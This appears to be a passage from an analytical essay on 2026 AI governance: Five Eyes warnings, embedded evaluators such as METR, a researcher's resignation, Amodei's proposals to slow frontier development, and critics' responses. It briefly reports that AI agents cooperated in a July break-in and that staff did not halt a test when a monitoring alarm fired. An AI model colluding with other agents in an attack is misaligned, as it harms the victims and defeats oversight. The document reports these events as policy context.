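The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies know more about attackers. Six of them signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) on June 22, and none of them sells AI models. They wrote that AI already lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used. But they published no test results or cases, and when they wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", they didn't explain who anticipates this or why.

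The agencies may also have learned some of this from the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic were working in April to give federal agencies access to their models. The statement doesn't show whether the agencies relied on company briefings or on their own tests and intelligence. In the first case it mostly repeats the developers' warnings, while in the second it strongly supports them.

Outside investigators can examine events in more depth, but usually only one at a time. The three who examined July's break-in found that the agents had cooperated, which was an unflattering finding for OpenAI. They could not have established how many other incidents there were, and California says that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of them.

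Evaluators who work inside a company could do more about this problem. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Such evaluators could learn, for example, whether staff stop a test when a monitoring tool raises an alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

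In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that this would work. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replied that banks accept them only because the government requires it. He also thought that evaluators earning a fifth as much as their Anthropic colleagues would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

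Karpf wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of his criticism, because METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. The promise doesn't answer Gyges's criticism, because a company can still end a voluntary arrangement. Ending it would embarrass the company, but a regulator can also impose penalties.

### The dispute after the letter

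On September 8, twelve days after the letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

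This exchange is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon no longer had an employer to promote, and few companies preparing to sell shares would want a senior researcher to tell the public that the company had no plan. The exchange is good evidence that some people inside the companies are sincerely afraid. They could still be wrong, since colleagues who read and discuss the same things can share a mistake. They also feared superintelligent AI in particular, so their fear adds little to the letter's case about cyberattacks.

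A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He noted that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He wanted evaluators inside companies, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

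Sacks did not believe AI developers who warned about their own systems. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of government approval of models. Under product liability, a company pays when its product harms someone, so officials don't have to decide beforehand what is safe.

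Liability works best when victims can identify the product and the company can afford the damages. Victims of AI-enabled attacks often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer owns. Stricter European liability rules are due to start on December 9, so there may soon be some evidence of how well liability works in practice.

Some people who distrusted Amodei's proposals wanted more regulation than Sacks did. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believed Amodei was genuinely concerned but put his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objected that Amodei wanted to make rivals adopt practices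 Anthropic already had. Such a rule would give Anthropic a head start. But a company that asked for rules it didn't follow itself would look worse, so the overlap between Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's practices is, on its own, weak evidence of a bad motive.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. On that view, a developer's warning is partly about its own conduct. He proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

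Parekh reports that Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, without a law requiring either step. This partly answers Sacks's challenge to slow down without permission. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants for everyone. Either a fear of falling behind rivals or a wish to get credit for restraint while giving up little would explain the difference.

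Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which would cost a small developer a larger share of its income, and Anthropic already does much of this work. The waiting period would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would most hold back companies whose models are good enough to speed up their own research, including Anthropic, and give their weaker rivals time to catch up.
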